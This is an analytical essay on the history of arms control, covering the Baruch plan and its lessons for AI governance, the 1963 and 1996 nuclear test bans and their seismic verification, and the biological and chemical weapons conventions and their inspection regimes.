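Stalin's determination to have a bomb is the simplest explanation for the plan's failure. He had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the American plan. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his either. Holloway concludes that Moscow wanted to deny Washington any political gain from its monopoly, and so criticised the American plan while offering an alternative that sounded reasonable. The bomb programme alone would be weaker evidence, because a government without a bomb might want one as insurance while it negotiated, just as the United States kept making bombs during the talks.

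The Americans may also have designed their terms to be refused. Zaidi and Dafoe cite the historian Shane Maddock, who sees the plan as a propaganda ploy, and they find that by mid-1946 the administration had lost hope and was negotiating only for show. But Baruch had argued for penalties inside the government well before Gromyko replied. He had even wanted to propose abolishing all weapons, but Secretary of State James Byrnes refused. Baruch seems to have believed in what he proposed. Wu more persuasively criticizes American officials for working hard to make cheating difficult while giving little thought to what Moscow could accept. Dropping the veto demand would not have settled the order of steps either, because that problem was already present in the Acheson-Lilienthal report, whose drafters seem to have been sincere.

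Both sides also had real reasons to worry about inspection. Soviet leaders feared that foreigners would find military targets and signs of weakness, and might unsettle the regime. American officials needed wide access to be sure that no secret programme existed, and the Soviet test of 1949 did surprise most of their intelligence analysts. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any inspections could have been thorough enough for Washington without Moscow seeing them as a threat to its existence.

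The archival record best supports the view that Stalin would have refused any plan that denied him a bomb. Even a more willing Soviet leader would probably have hesitated because of the problem of inspection. The evidence of deliberate American sabotage is much weaker, though there is plenty of evidence of American indifference to Soviet concerns. Washington never offered to disarm early, so no one can know how Stalin would have responded.

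Although Hiroshima had shown what the bomb could do, neither government was very afraid of an arms race. Many American officials believed that the Soviet Union lacked the uranium and the industry to catch up soon. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, Stalin did not appear to fear the bomb's destructive effects or a race, and expected to catch up or to compensate with larger conventional forces. In the terms of the earlier worked example, L was too low for either government to prefer mutual restraint to racing.

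### The nuclear analogy for AI

Writers on AI return to 1946 because it is a rare case of a state seriously considering giving up a monopoly on a powerful technology. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that radical proposals can become official policy when a technology seems dangerous enough, but that support for them may be shallow. They also think such plans may need the backing of "realists", people who judge foreign policy mainly by national power. Baruch's appointment shows the drawback of that backing, since he reassured Congress but made the plan harder for Moscow to accept.

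The blogger Signore Galilei, in *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), suggests that partial, targeted measures may be far more feasible than a single authority with a monopoly, which bears on proposals for a joint international AI project. The campaign group ControlAI, in *Cold War to Code War*, stresses that states resist giving up sovereignty and wants agreements that make doing so politically easier. The IAEA's record gives some support to partial measures. It began work in 1957 with much weaker powers than Baruch's Authority and has survived, and the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later built on it. But three countries already had the bomb by 1957, so the IAEA's survival does not show that a modest plan would have kept the Soviet Union from building one.

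AI may differ too much from the bomb for these lessons to apply. Zaidi and Dafoe list many differences, most of which make AI look harder to control. Private companies play a larger role in AI. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and states can restrict nuclear materials without disrupting much other industry. A country that can retaliate after a nuclear attack gains little from more bombs, whereas AI's military value has no obvious ceiling. On the other hand, the great powers of 1946 knew less about each other than today's do, and their interests clashed more directly. Zaidi and Dafoe also described AI in 2021 as broadly held, which is less true now that so few companies build frontier systems.

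Zaidi and Dafoe also warn that 1946 is a single case, and that one large shock could have changed its outcome. One historian they cite speculates that if Stalin had died in autumn 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore look for lessons mainly in how officials reasoned and made decisions, and less in the plan's failure.

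## The nuclear test bans of 1963 and 1996

In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. They had spent five years trying to ban all tests, and had failed largely because they could not agree on how to check for underground explosions. A second treaty, finished in 1996, bans all tests. Most countries have ratified it, but thirty years later it is still not in force.

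### Fallout in milk and teeth

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, in a test called Castle Bravo. Its yield was 15 megatons, equal to 15 million tons of TNT and about two and a half times what its designers had predicted. Radioactive ash fell on the Lucky Dragon, a Japanese tuna boat with 23 men aboard. One man died and several others fell seriously ill, and debris from a Soviet test fell on part of Japan later that year (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996). By August 1955 more than 30 million people in Japan had signed petitions against nuclear weapons.

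Fallout also reached people who lived far from any test. A large explosion lifts radioactive material into the stratosphere, and rain and snow bring it down over months and years. One component, strontium-90, behaves chemically like calcium. Plants take it up from the soil, cows eat the plants, and children who drink the milk build it into their bones and teeth. The Committee for Nuclear Information's *Baby Tooth Survey*, a booklet for parents in St. Louis, explained this chain and estimated that about half of the strontium-90 in the human diet came from milk.

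Milk was easy to sample, and the US Public Health Service went from five sampling stations in 1957 to sixty in 1960, according to Shumway's *Mathematical Model of Transport Mechanisms Influencing Strontium 90 Levels in Milk*. Between May 1957 and April 1958, milk in St. Louis averaged about 12 percent of the strontium-90 concentration then considered permissible for the general public, compared with 5 to 7 percent in the other four cities. The national average peaked in June 1963 at 32 picocuries (a unit of radioactivity) per gram of calcium. A litre of milk contains a little over a gram of calcium, so the peak was about half the limit used in 1958.

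The Committee for Nuclear Information, a group of St. Louis scientists and other citizens, began collecting baby teeth in December 1958. Schools, libraries and drugstores handed out forms, and children sent in 10,000 teeth in one month of 1960. *St. Louis Baby Tooth Survey, 1959-1970*, from Washington University in St. Louis, puts the final collection at almost 300,000. The university's dental researchers found that strontium-90 rose 100-fold in the teeth of children born between 1945 and 1965, and rose and fell with bomb tests. *Incisors in the heartland*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, gives a 50-fold rise between children born in 1950 and those born in 1963.

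These figures came too late to influence the treaty. Children start to lose their baby teeth at about six, so nobody could measure the teeth of children born in 1963 until the end of the decade. The results that the physician Eric Reiss presented to the Senate in 1963 came from children born no later than about 1957, before the heaviest testing. Washington University in St. Louis credits the early results with helping to persuade President Kennedy to negotiate. They probably added to the pressure, but the United States was already discussing a ban before the survey began.

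A laboratory could measure strontium-90 from fallout in a bottle of milk, and nuclear explosions were the only important source of it in food. The number of people fallout would harm was much less certain. The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more cancer deaths if testing continued, while the physicist Edward Teller, a leading promoter of nuclear weapons, answered that smoking shortened lives far more. Both could have been right, since a tiny added risk for each person can still mean many deaths across the world. *Statistical modeling of trends in infant mortality after atmospheric nuclear weapons testing* cites an estimate that atmospheric tests exposed the world's population to fifty times the collective radiation dose from the Chernobyl accident.

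Campaigners acted while this dispute continued. In January 1958 Pauling gave the United Nations a petition in which more than 9,000 scientists called for a test ban, and in November 1961 tens of thousands of American women joined a one-day protest called Women Strike for Peace. The St. Louis committee took no official position on testing, which may have helped it win the cooperation of schools and dentists.

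Fallout also delayed weapons tests. In 1956 American testers had to wait up to three weeks for winds that would keep local fallout acceptable, and they began to develop underground testing. On 19 September 1957 they set off Rainier, a small explosion of 1.7 kilotons (equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT), under the Nevada desert, and all its radioactive products stayed underground.

### What seismographs could tell apart

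As in 1946, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the order of steps. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, while the United States wanted the controls first. In 1957 the Soviet Union moved closer to the American position by accepting control posts on its territory before a ban. The two sides then asked scientists whether controls would work.

The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958. Eight countries sent scientists, but the CIA's Herbert Scoville writes in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban* that it was in effect a meeting between the Soviet Union and the West. The experts agreed that radioactive debris and sound waves would reveal tests in the air, and that sound waves in the sea would reveal tests under water. A deep underground test would release no debris, so the only sign detectable from a distance would be seismic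 waves, which earthquakes also make.

The scientists knew of one way to tell an explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes rock outward in every direction, so the first wave to arrive should push the ground up at every seismograph, whereas an earthquake should pull it down at some of them. In practice, background noise often hid the first movement. *Seismograph diplomacy* explains that instruments also differed so much between countries that records were hard to compare. The scientists had data from only one underground nuclear explosion, Rainier.

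The number of stations depended on how small an explosion they had to identify. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations worldwide. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, each with about ten seismographs, which would identify 90 percent of events equivalent to five kilotons or more. Estimates of how many events would remain unidentified ranged from 20 to 100 a year. The West wanted to inspect every suspicious event, while the Soviet Union wanted to decide case by case, with a veto for each member of the control commission.

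Formal negotiations opened on 31 October 1958, and within months new American data had undermined the compromise. In January 1959 the American delegate reported that underground tests in Nevada the previous October had produced weaker signals than expected. Many more earthquakes could therefore be mistaken for a test of a given size, and the agreed network would reliably identify explosions only above about 20 kilotons. The Air Force seismologist Carl Romney told Congress that 100 to 500 earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton tests. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity, a method called decoupling, might make its signal 300 times weaker. Soviet delegates asked why a government that wanted a ban would spend money on ways to evade it.

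The American estimates were far too pessimistic. Richards and Zavales put the true number of such earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China at about zero a year. In the 1960s, seismologists found a much better way to tell earthquakes from explosions, by comparing the waves that travel through the deep earth with those that spread along its surface. When the deep waves are equally strong, an earthquake's surface waves are several times larger than an explosion's. By the late 1960s, American seismologists could monitor tests as well as their government had wanted in 1963, without the Geneva network.

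Negotiators in 1959 could not have known this. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement*, which covered ways to improve detection, warned that its estimates rested on a small sample of tests. The scientists also had to answer a partly political question, since how much undetected cheating a government can tolerate depends on what it thinks the cheating would gain.

### Twenty inspections or three

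Both sides gradually narrowed the dispute to how many times a year foreign inspectors could visit the sites of suspicious events on Soviet territory.

| | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Every suspicious unidentified event | Case by case, with a veto |
| Early 1960 | About 20 a year | No agreed number |
| Spring 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than before, with no figure given | None |
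| Winter of 1962–63 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |

By 1962 the Americans expected only 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the size they cared about. Suppose there were twelve, one of them a secret test, and that inspectors chose sites at random and always found the evidence if they went to the right place. Three inspections, the Soviet number, would catch the test 25 percent of the time, and eight, the American number, would catch it 67 percent of the time. If three of the twelve events were secret tests, the chances of catching at least one would be 62 and 98 percent. Eight inspections would have given much better protection against a single test, but even three would have made a series of tests risky.

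Soviet leaders said inspectors would spy, and they did not treat their offer of three inspections as an opening bid. In April 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three because he believed Washington would settle for that number. When the Americans asked for eight, he felt they had made him look foolish.

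The collapse of a moratorium had already damaged trust. From late 1958 the three powers had stopped testing under a political commitment with no verification and no agreed notice period. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961 with a series that included the largest bomb ever exploded, at more than 50 megatons. It had clearly been preparing the series for some time, while the United States had not let its laboratories buy even cable, in case that looked like preparation for a test.

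### The secret half of the Cuban settlement

In October 1962 American spy planes photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba. Kennedy announced a naval blockade and demanded their removal. On 26 October Khrushchev offered to withdraw the missiles if the United States promised not to invade the island. The next day he publicly added the condition that the United States also remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey.

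Kennedy could accept the first condition in public, because he could present a promise not to invade Cuba as a reward for Soviet withdrawal. The second condition, removing the fifteen Jupiter missiles from Turkey, was harder to accept. The missiles were close to obsolete, but Turkey was an ally and wanted them. If Kennedy had traded them away under threat, other allies might have concluded that Washington would bargain with their defences too.

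President Kennedy therefore split the settlement into a public part and a secret one. On the evening of 27 October his brother Robert, the attorney general, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the Jupiters would leave Turkey within four or five months, but that Moscow must never mention it. Khrushchev announced the Soviet withdrawal the next morning. When he later sent a letter recording the Turkish part of the bargain, Robert Kennedy handed it back, so Khrushchev had to rely on the president's word. The Jupiters left Turkey by the end of April 1963.

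President Kennedy and eight advisers knew of the promise when Robert Kennedy delivered it. They did not tell Vice President Lyndon Johnson, the military chiefs, Congress, or the Turkish government. Khrushchev informed his senior colleagues but did not consult Fidel Castro, the leader of Cuba, about the settlement. Castro then refused to admit UN inspectors, whose checks were a condition of Kennedy's pledge not to invade Cuba. Soviet crews instead uncovered the missiles on the decks of departing ships so that American ships and aircraft could count them. Kennedy never made the pledge a formal agreement, but the United States did not invade.

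Keeping the missile trade secret protected Kennedy at the expense of Khrushchev, who had won a real concession but could not reveal it outside his government. To most of the world he seemed to have backed down, and the colleagues who removed him in 1964 included his actions in Cuba among their complaints. The secrecy also harmed Americans. Officials told Congress in 1963 that there had been no deal. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador to the UN, had suggested trading the Turkish missiles during the crisis, and a magazine article in December 1962 cited an unnamed official who compared his suggestion to appeasing Hitler.

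The most lasting harm from the secret was the false lesson that firmness alone had been enough. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser and one of the eight, wrote in 1988 that the secret had misled colleagues, allies and successors into believing this. Johnson became president in 1963 without having heard the full story. Robert Kennedy's memoir, published in 1969, obscured how explicit the promise had been, which its editor, Theodore Sorensen, admitted only in 1989. It is hard to show that knowing the truth would have changed any later decision. Secrecy was still probably justified, because both armed forces were on alert on the night of 27 October and a public trade might have taken days to arrange with Turkey and the other allies.

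### Ten days in Moscow

Richards and Zavales write that the crisis persuaded both governments they needed better relations and made them more willing to moderate their positions. That winter the Soviet Union restored its offer of two or three inspections and agreed to consider sealed automatic seismographs, or "black boxes", on its territory. But the crisis had not made inspections any easier to settle. Talks about the boxes ended in January 1963 with the Americans wanting at least seven and the Soviet side accepting three.

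The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union could still agree on a ban that needed no inspections. President Eisenhower had suggested banning only tests in the ocean and the lower atmosphere in April 1959, and the United States and Britain had proposed a complete draft of a partial ban in August 1962. The Soviet Union had rejected both because they left underground testing legal. On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev accepted a partial ban and, for the first time, did not insist on a moratorium on underground tests. The Soviet quarrel with China was probably one of his reasons, along with the Cuban missile crisis. The quarrel was public by then, and a Chinese delegation was in Moscow that month arguing against his policy of coexistence with the West.

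Negotiations began in Moscow on 15 July. The Americans tried once more for a complete ban, but the only seismologist in their delegation could not get a meeting with his Soviet counterparts, who were supposedly all out of town. Within days the delegations turned to the 1962 draft, and they agreed on a text on 25 July.

The 1963 treaty has five short articles and no inspectors or control posts. Each side could watch for tests from outside the other's territory, using its own aircraft and instruments. The treaty also bans any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the testing state's borders, so a government could not cover a bomb with a little earth and call the test underground. An American panel had warned in 1962 that some of the tests the treaty later banned, those in lakes or in space, would be hard to detect. But a government that could test legally underground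 had little reason to risk being caught.

The 1963 treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Kennedy still had to satisfy the American military chiefs, whose support he thought essential for winning the Senate. He agreed to their four requests: an extensive underground test programme, well-funded laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric tests, and better monitoring. The request for readiness reflected the Soviet Union's surprise resumption of atmospheric testing in 1961. The Senate approved the treaty in September by 80 votes to 19, and it took effect in October.

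### Testing moves underground

By the end of 1963, 113 more countries had signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. France and China refused. France wanted to perfect its new arsenal with atmospheric tests, and China was still developing its first bomb, which it tested in October 1964. The treaty could take effect without them because it required ratification only by its three original signatories, which carried out most of the world's tests. France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but fallout was far lower than in the early 1960s.

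The treaty did much less to slow the arms race. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission at the time, later wrote that the promises to the military chiefs had done serious harm to disarmament. The treaty may also have weakened the campaign for a complete ban, since underground tests put little strontium-90 into milk. But if the three powers had held out for a complete ban in 1963, they would probably have kept testing in the air for years and might never have agreed.

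A treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?*, it then stalled in the US Senate amid arguments over Soviet cheating. Geology helps explain the suspicion. Rock under the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan carries seismic waves better than the rock in Nevada, so an explosion there produces a stronger signal. Richards and Zavales give formulas linking yield to magnitude at each site, where Y is the yield in kilotons:

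- Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 log Y
- Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y

A legal 150-kiloton Soviet test would have had a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to that signal would have calculated a yield of about 470 kilotons, three times the limit.

### Forty-four vetoes

Negotiations on a Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) opened in Geneva in January 1994. By then seismology was a much smaller obstacle. The treaty provides for 170 seismic stations, the same number as a network designed in 1960, along with instruments that detect sound in the air and sea and others that sample the air for radioactive material. Richards and Zavales estimate that the fifty main seismic stations can detect events in Eurasia and North America down to about magnitude 3.25. The American proposal of 1960 would have banned only explosions above magnitude 4.75, where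 signals are about thirty times stronger than at 3.25.

The Geneva conference worked by consensus, so India was able to block the treaty text in August 1996. Supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote on 10 September. IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) describes this as an unusual route for a disarmament treaty.

That vote got around India's veto over the text, but the treaty's conditions for entry into force gave India another veto. Reaching Critical Will's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* explains that the treaty takes effect 180 days after ratification by all 44 listed conference members with nuclear power or research reactors. Russia, China and Britain, among others, had insisted on a rule that would bring in India, Pakistan and Israel, so that none of those three could keep testing while the established nuclear powers were bound. India objected to being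 named in a treaty it had said it would not sign.

A rule of this kind is very hard to meet even when most governments are willing. If each of the 44 states had an independent 95 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be only about 10 percent. The 1987 ozone agreement, by contrast, could take effect with a fraction of its eventual members.

By September 2026, 188 countries had signed the CTBT and 179 had ratified it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. Tonga ratified most recently, in July 2026, and CTBTO's *Tonga Ratifies CTBT, Completing Treaty Universalisation in Pacific Region* (2026) calls this the last ratification needed in the Pacific region. It brought entry into force no closer, because Tonga is not one of the 44 countries that must ratify before the treaty takes effect. Ratifications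 from nine of the 44 are still missing.

| Missing country | Signed | Ratified | Confirmed nuclear tests since the treaty opened for signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1996 | No | None |
| China | 1996 | No | None |
| Russia | 1996 | In 2000, revoked in 2023 | None |
| Egypt, Iran and Israel | 1996 | No | None |
| India | No | No | 1998 |
| Pakistan | No | No | 1998 |
| North Korea | No | No | Six, from 2006 to 2017 |

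President Clinton was the first to sign the 1996 treaty, but in 1999 the Senate rejected it by 51 votes to 48, far short of the two-thirds it needed. Republican senators argued that it would hinder the modernization of American weapons and that other countries would cheat undetected. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

Each missing country also gives governments that do not want the treaty an excuse. When Russia revoked its ratification in November 2023, during its war in Ukraine, it cited the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. When Iran signed, it objected to Israel's place in the same regional group, in a declaration printed in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* in the Dutch government's Treaty Database. Even a government that wants the treaty gains little by ratifying early.

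### Testing since 1996

Even so, nuclear testing has nearly stopped. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea are known to have tested since the treaty opened for signature, and the last known test was in September 2017. The treaty is part of the reason, because signatories have a duty not to defeat its purpose and the monitoring network, already run by a preparatory organization in Vienna, makes a secret test of significant size risky. But the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped by 1992, before negotiations began, and the established nuclear powers had less need to test after decades of practice. France and China are better evidence of the treaty's influence, since both finished a last series of tests during the negotiations and then stopped.

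The restraint has looked less secure since October 2025, when President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, quickly denied any plan for nuclear explosions, and by late September 2026 the United States had not carried one out. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that Trump accused Russia and China of testing, which both deny. Funding difficulties also threaten the monitoring work, according to the Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

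The accusation against China revives the argument of 1959. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) describes an American experiment meant to help detect muffled tests of the kind China is alleged to be conducting in secret. The CTBT provides for on-site inspections to settle such cases, but no government can demand one until the treaty is in force.

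## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

In the Geneva Protocol of 1925, governments promised not to use poison gas or germs in war, but they could still make and store both. Two later treaties banned making and storing them. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972, after less than three years of negotiation, and has no inspectors. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) followed in January 1993, after about two decades of talks, and has hundreds of staff to check compliance.

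Both treaties cover dual-use materials, so their bans depend on the purpose as well as the substance. A laboratory may keep a small amount of anthrax to test a vaccine, but no government may stockpile it to fill bombs.

### A weapon the generals could spare

In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stocks. His advisers thought the weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, their spread depends on the wind, and an infection can reach the attacker's own side. James Lewis of the think tank CEPA still describes them as easy to make but hard to use. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter a germ attack, and it would benefit if poorer countries gave up a cheap way of killing large numbers of people.

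Armies had used gas on a large scale and both superpowers held big stocks of it, so Britain proposed in 1968 that negotiators deal with biological weapons separately. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971.

The BWC does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union had long resisted them, and the United States did not think they were worth insisting on. The United States was giving up its biological weapons anyway, and its officials believed that Soviet cheating would not change the military balance much. A party that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The treaty took effect in 1975, after 22 ratifications, and had 189 parties by 2025, according to The Washington Times (2025). Any party may withdraw on three months' notice by citing extraordinary events.

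### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention without withdrawing from it. Within about two years of signing, it set up Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that developed germ weapons under the cover of a civilian medical enterprise. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, who moved to the United States in 1992, estimated that the whole Soviet programme had employed about 60,000 people at its peak. He also wrote that he and his colleagues had never believed Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

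Much of what outsiders know about the programme comes from Alibek and other former insiders, and some of it is hard to confirm, but the physical evidence at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan is strong. Alibek said the factory there could make about 300 tonnes of anthrax in a wartime production run. American teams who later helped dismantle it found ten 20,000-litre fermenters.

An accident had nearly exposed the programme much earlier. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some respected American scientists found that explanation plausible, but American intelligence suspected a weapons plant, and the dispute lasted for more than a decade. In 1992 outside scientists visited the city and found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

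Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. American and British experts visited four of its sites in January 1991. They saw equipment that seemed far too large for vaccine research, but their hosts insisted that the work was defensive.

President Boris Yeltsin ended the official denials in 1992. He banned offensive biological work in April and told a newspaper in May that the military had caused the Sverdlovsk deaths. Russia then agreed to let American and British teams visit its laboratories, but the visits stopped within a few years and never included the main military laboratories. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) points out that defectors exposed the Soviet programme, which the BWC had failed to detect.

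### The protocol of 2001

The Soviet revelations and the discovery of an Iraqi biological weapons programme persuaded many governments that the BWC needed checks. They began negotiating a verification protocol in 1995. Under the 2001 draft, countries would have declared their most relevant sites, such as biodefence laboratories and large vaccine plants. Inspectors would have visited a random selection of these sites with two weeks' notice, and could have investigated suspected violations.

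The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would do little to catch or deter cheating and would put military and business secrets at risk. Washington also feared that it would weaken export controls on sensitive equipment. Supporters replied that American negotiators had helped weaken the inspections they now called inadequate. The criticism seems fair, but stronger inspections would have put more secrets at risk.

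In September 2001 the New York Times reported on one of the projects the government had wanted to protect. The United States had secretly built a small germ plant from commercially available equipment as part of its biodefence research, to see whether a terrorist or hostile state could do the same unnoticed. American officials considered the project legal, but an inspector who found a similar plant in another country would have had good reason to suspect a violation.

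At the end of the year, the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate. Discussion of verification has largely stagnated since then, according to *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump’s UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity* (Fluegel, 2025).

### How the chemical convention works

The CWC took effect in April 1997, 180 days after the 65th ratification. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which is based in The Hague and has about 500 staff. The BWC has a support unit with only a handful of staff.

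Each CWC party had to declare its weapons and weapons factories, and OPCW inspectors watched as it destroyed them. Parties also report every year on civilian plants that handle certain chemicals. The treaty sorts these chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how widely industry uses them.

| Type of chemical | Example | Yearly amount that a site must declare | Yearly amount that opens it to routine inspection |
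|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and close relatives, with few peaceful uses | Sarin, mustard gas | More than 100 grams | Every declared site |
| Ingredients with limited commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | More than 1 tonne, for most | More than 10 tonnes, for most |
| Chemicals that industry makes in bulk | Phosgene, used in plastics and as a weapon in the First World War | More than 30 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |
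| Most other organic chemicals | Ordinary industrial products | More than 200 tonnes | More than 200 tonnes |

Inspectors give civilian plants two to five days' notice. They compare the records with the equipment and look for signs that the plant has made something it did not declare.

A challenge inspection is meant to find hidden sites. Any party can demand one anywhere on another party's territory. The accused government cannot refuse, and it gets only twelve hours' notice before the inspectors reach the country. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop a frivolous request, but only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within twelve hours.

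The accused government may still protect unrelated secrets under rules called managed access. It can cover equipment, switch off computers or limit inspectors to a few rooms they choose at random. It can also keep them outside the site's perimeter for up to 108 hours after they enter the country, which might be long enough to move or destroy some evidence.

No party has requested a challenge inspection. One likely reason is that if the accuser sends inspectors to the wrong building, the accused state gets a clean report. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned of the site, and its request invites a challenge in return. The threat of inspection may have deterred some cheating, but it weakens with each year that nobody requests one.

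### What the chemical companies wanted

Chemical companies helped design these rules. From the late 1970s, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members made about 90 percent of basic industrial chemicals in the United States, advised American negotiators. Governments and companies met at a conference in Canberra in 1989, and several countries held trial inspections at working factories. The trials showed which records inspectors needed and which would reveal a manufacturing process.

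Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that the companies pressed for limits on inspections to protect trade secrets. The companies got tonnage thresholds, caps on the number of visits and strict rules on confidential data. OPCW inspectors can also set their analytical instruments to report only chemicals on the treaty's lists, so a sample does not reveal the rest of a company's recipe.

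Chemical companies also had reasons to want the treaty. None wanted to be known as a supplier of poison gas, and the CWC restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that have not joined. The American chemical industry association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the United States stayed out. Its support helped the treaty pass the Senate in April 1997, by 74 votes to 26. But Congress then passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis. Other countries could cite these exceptions to justify their own.

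Drug companies were much less willing to accept routine visits under the BWC protocol than chemical companies had been to accept inspections under the CWC. A drug company's most valuable secret may be a strain of microbe, and a rival who obtained a few cells could grow more. Chemical companies had also begun working with negotiators years before the CWC was finished, while many drug companies saw the protocol mainly as a threat.

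### Destruction and violations

Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention declared about 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, most of it Russian or American. Russia finished destroying its declared stock in September 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both long after the original deadline of 2007. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons verified the destruction of all declared stocks, so the treaty removed most of the world's known chemical weapons. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan have not joined.

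Undeclared weapons have been a bigger problem. Libya joined in 2004 but hid some mustard gas shells, which its new government reported after the fall of Muammar Gaddafi in 2011. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. It gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators later found that its forces had continued to use sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is especially hard to control because water treatment plants need it.

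Russia protected Syria at the UN by vetoing an extension of the main investigation in 2017. The OPCW's members responded in 2018 by giving the organisation power to name those responsible for attacks. In 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights, which was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons against civilians. After President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, the new government let inspectors look for what remained of the chemical weapons programme. The OPCW said more than 100 sites might be involved.

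Russia has faced accusations of its own. In March 2018, less than six months after it finished destroying its declared stock, attackers in England poisoned a former Russian spy with Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026), Britain accused them of helping to develop Novichok and the poison believed to have killed the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in 2024.

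Wasil and colleagues conclude from their case studies that verification is essential and that the lack of it has undermined the BWC. The Soviet biological weapons programme supports this conclusion. But Syria violated the chemical weapons treaty even though it had inspectors, and most BWC parties seem to have complied without inspections. Chemical weapons inspectors have succeeded most clearly at confirming that willing governments had destroyed the weapons they declared.

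### When inspection reveals too much

In 2001, the United States objected that inspections would catch too little and reveal too much. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states seldom limit their weapons because inspections thorough enough to detect cheating may also help a rival plan an attack. Fear of cheating cannot be the whole explanation, because a state could always prove its compliance by letting its rival inspect everything.

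Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The watching state offers concessions in return for restraint and withdraws them if it discovers cheating. Leaving out a small discount for time, the first state will not cheat in secret if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that one round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects work that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watching state can offer for restraint, G is what the weapon would be worth to the cheat, and k is the cost of the work. The left side is the reward a cheat can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected profit.

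Suppose λ is 10 percent, S is 10 and k is 1 (these numbers are invented). If the weapon is worth 20, the deal holds even with no chance of early detection. If it is worth 50, the chance of detection must be at least 33 percent, and if it is worth 100, at least 89 percent.

Spies and satellites may provide enough detection by themselves, as they did for the battleships of the 1920s. Otherwise the state must admit inspectors. In the model, beyond some level of openness, the watching state learns so much that it would do better to attack or build up its own forces than to keep the deal. If that point comes at a detection rate of 60 percent, the two states can still agree to ban the weapon worth 50, but not the one worth 100.

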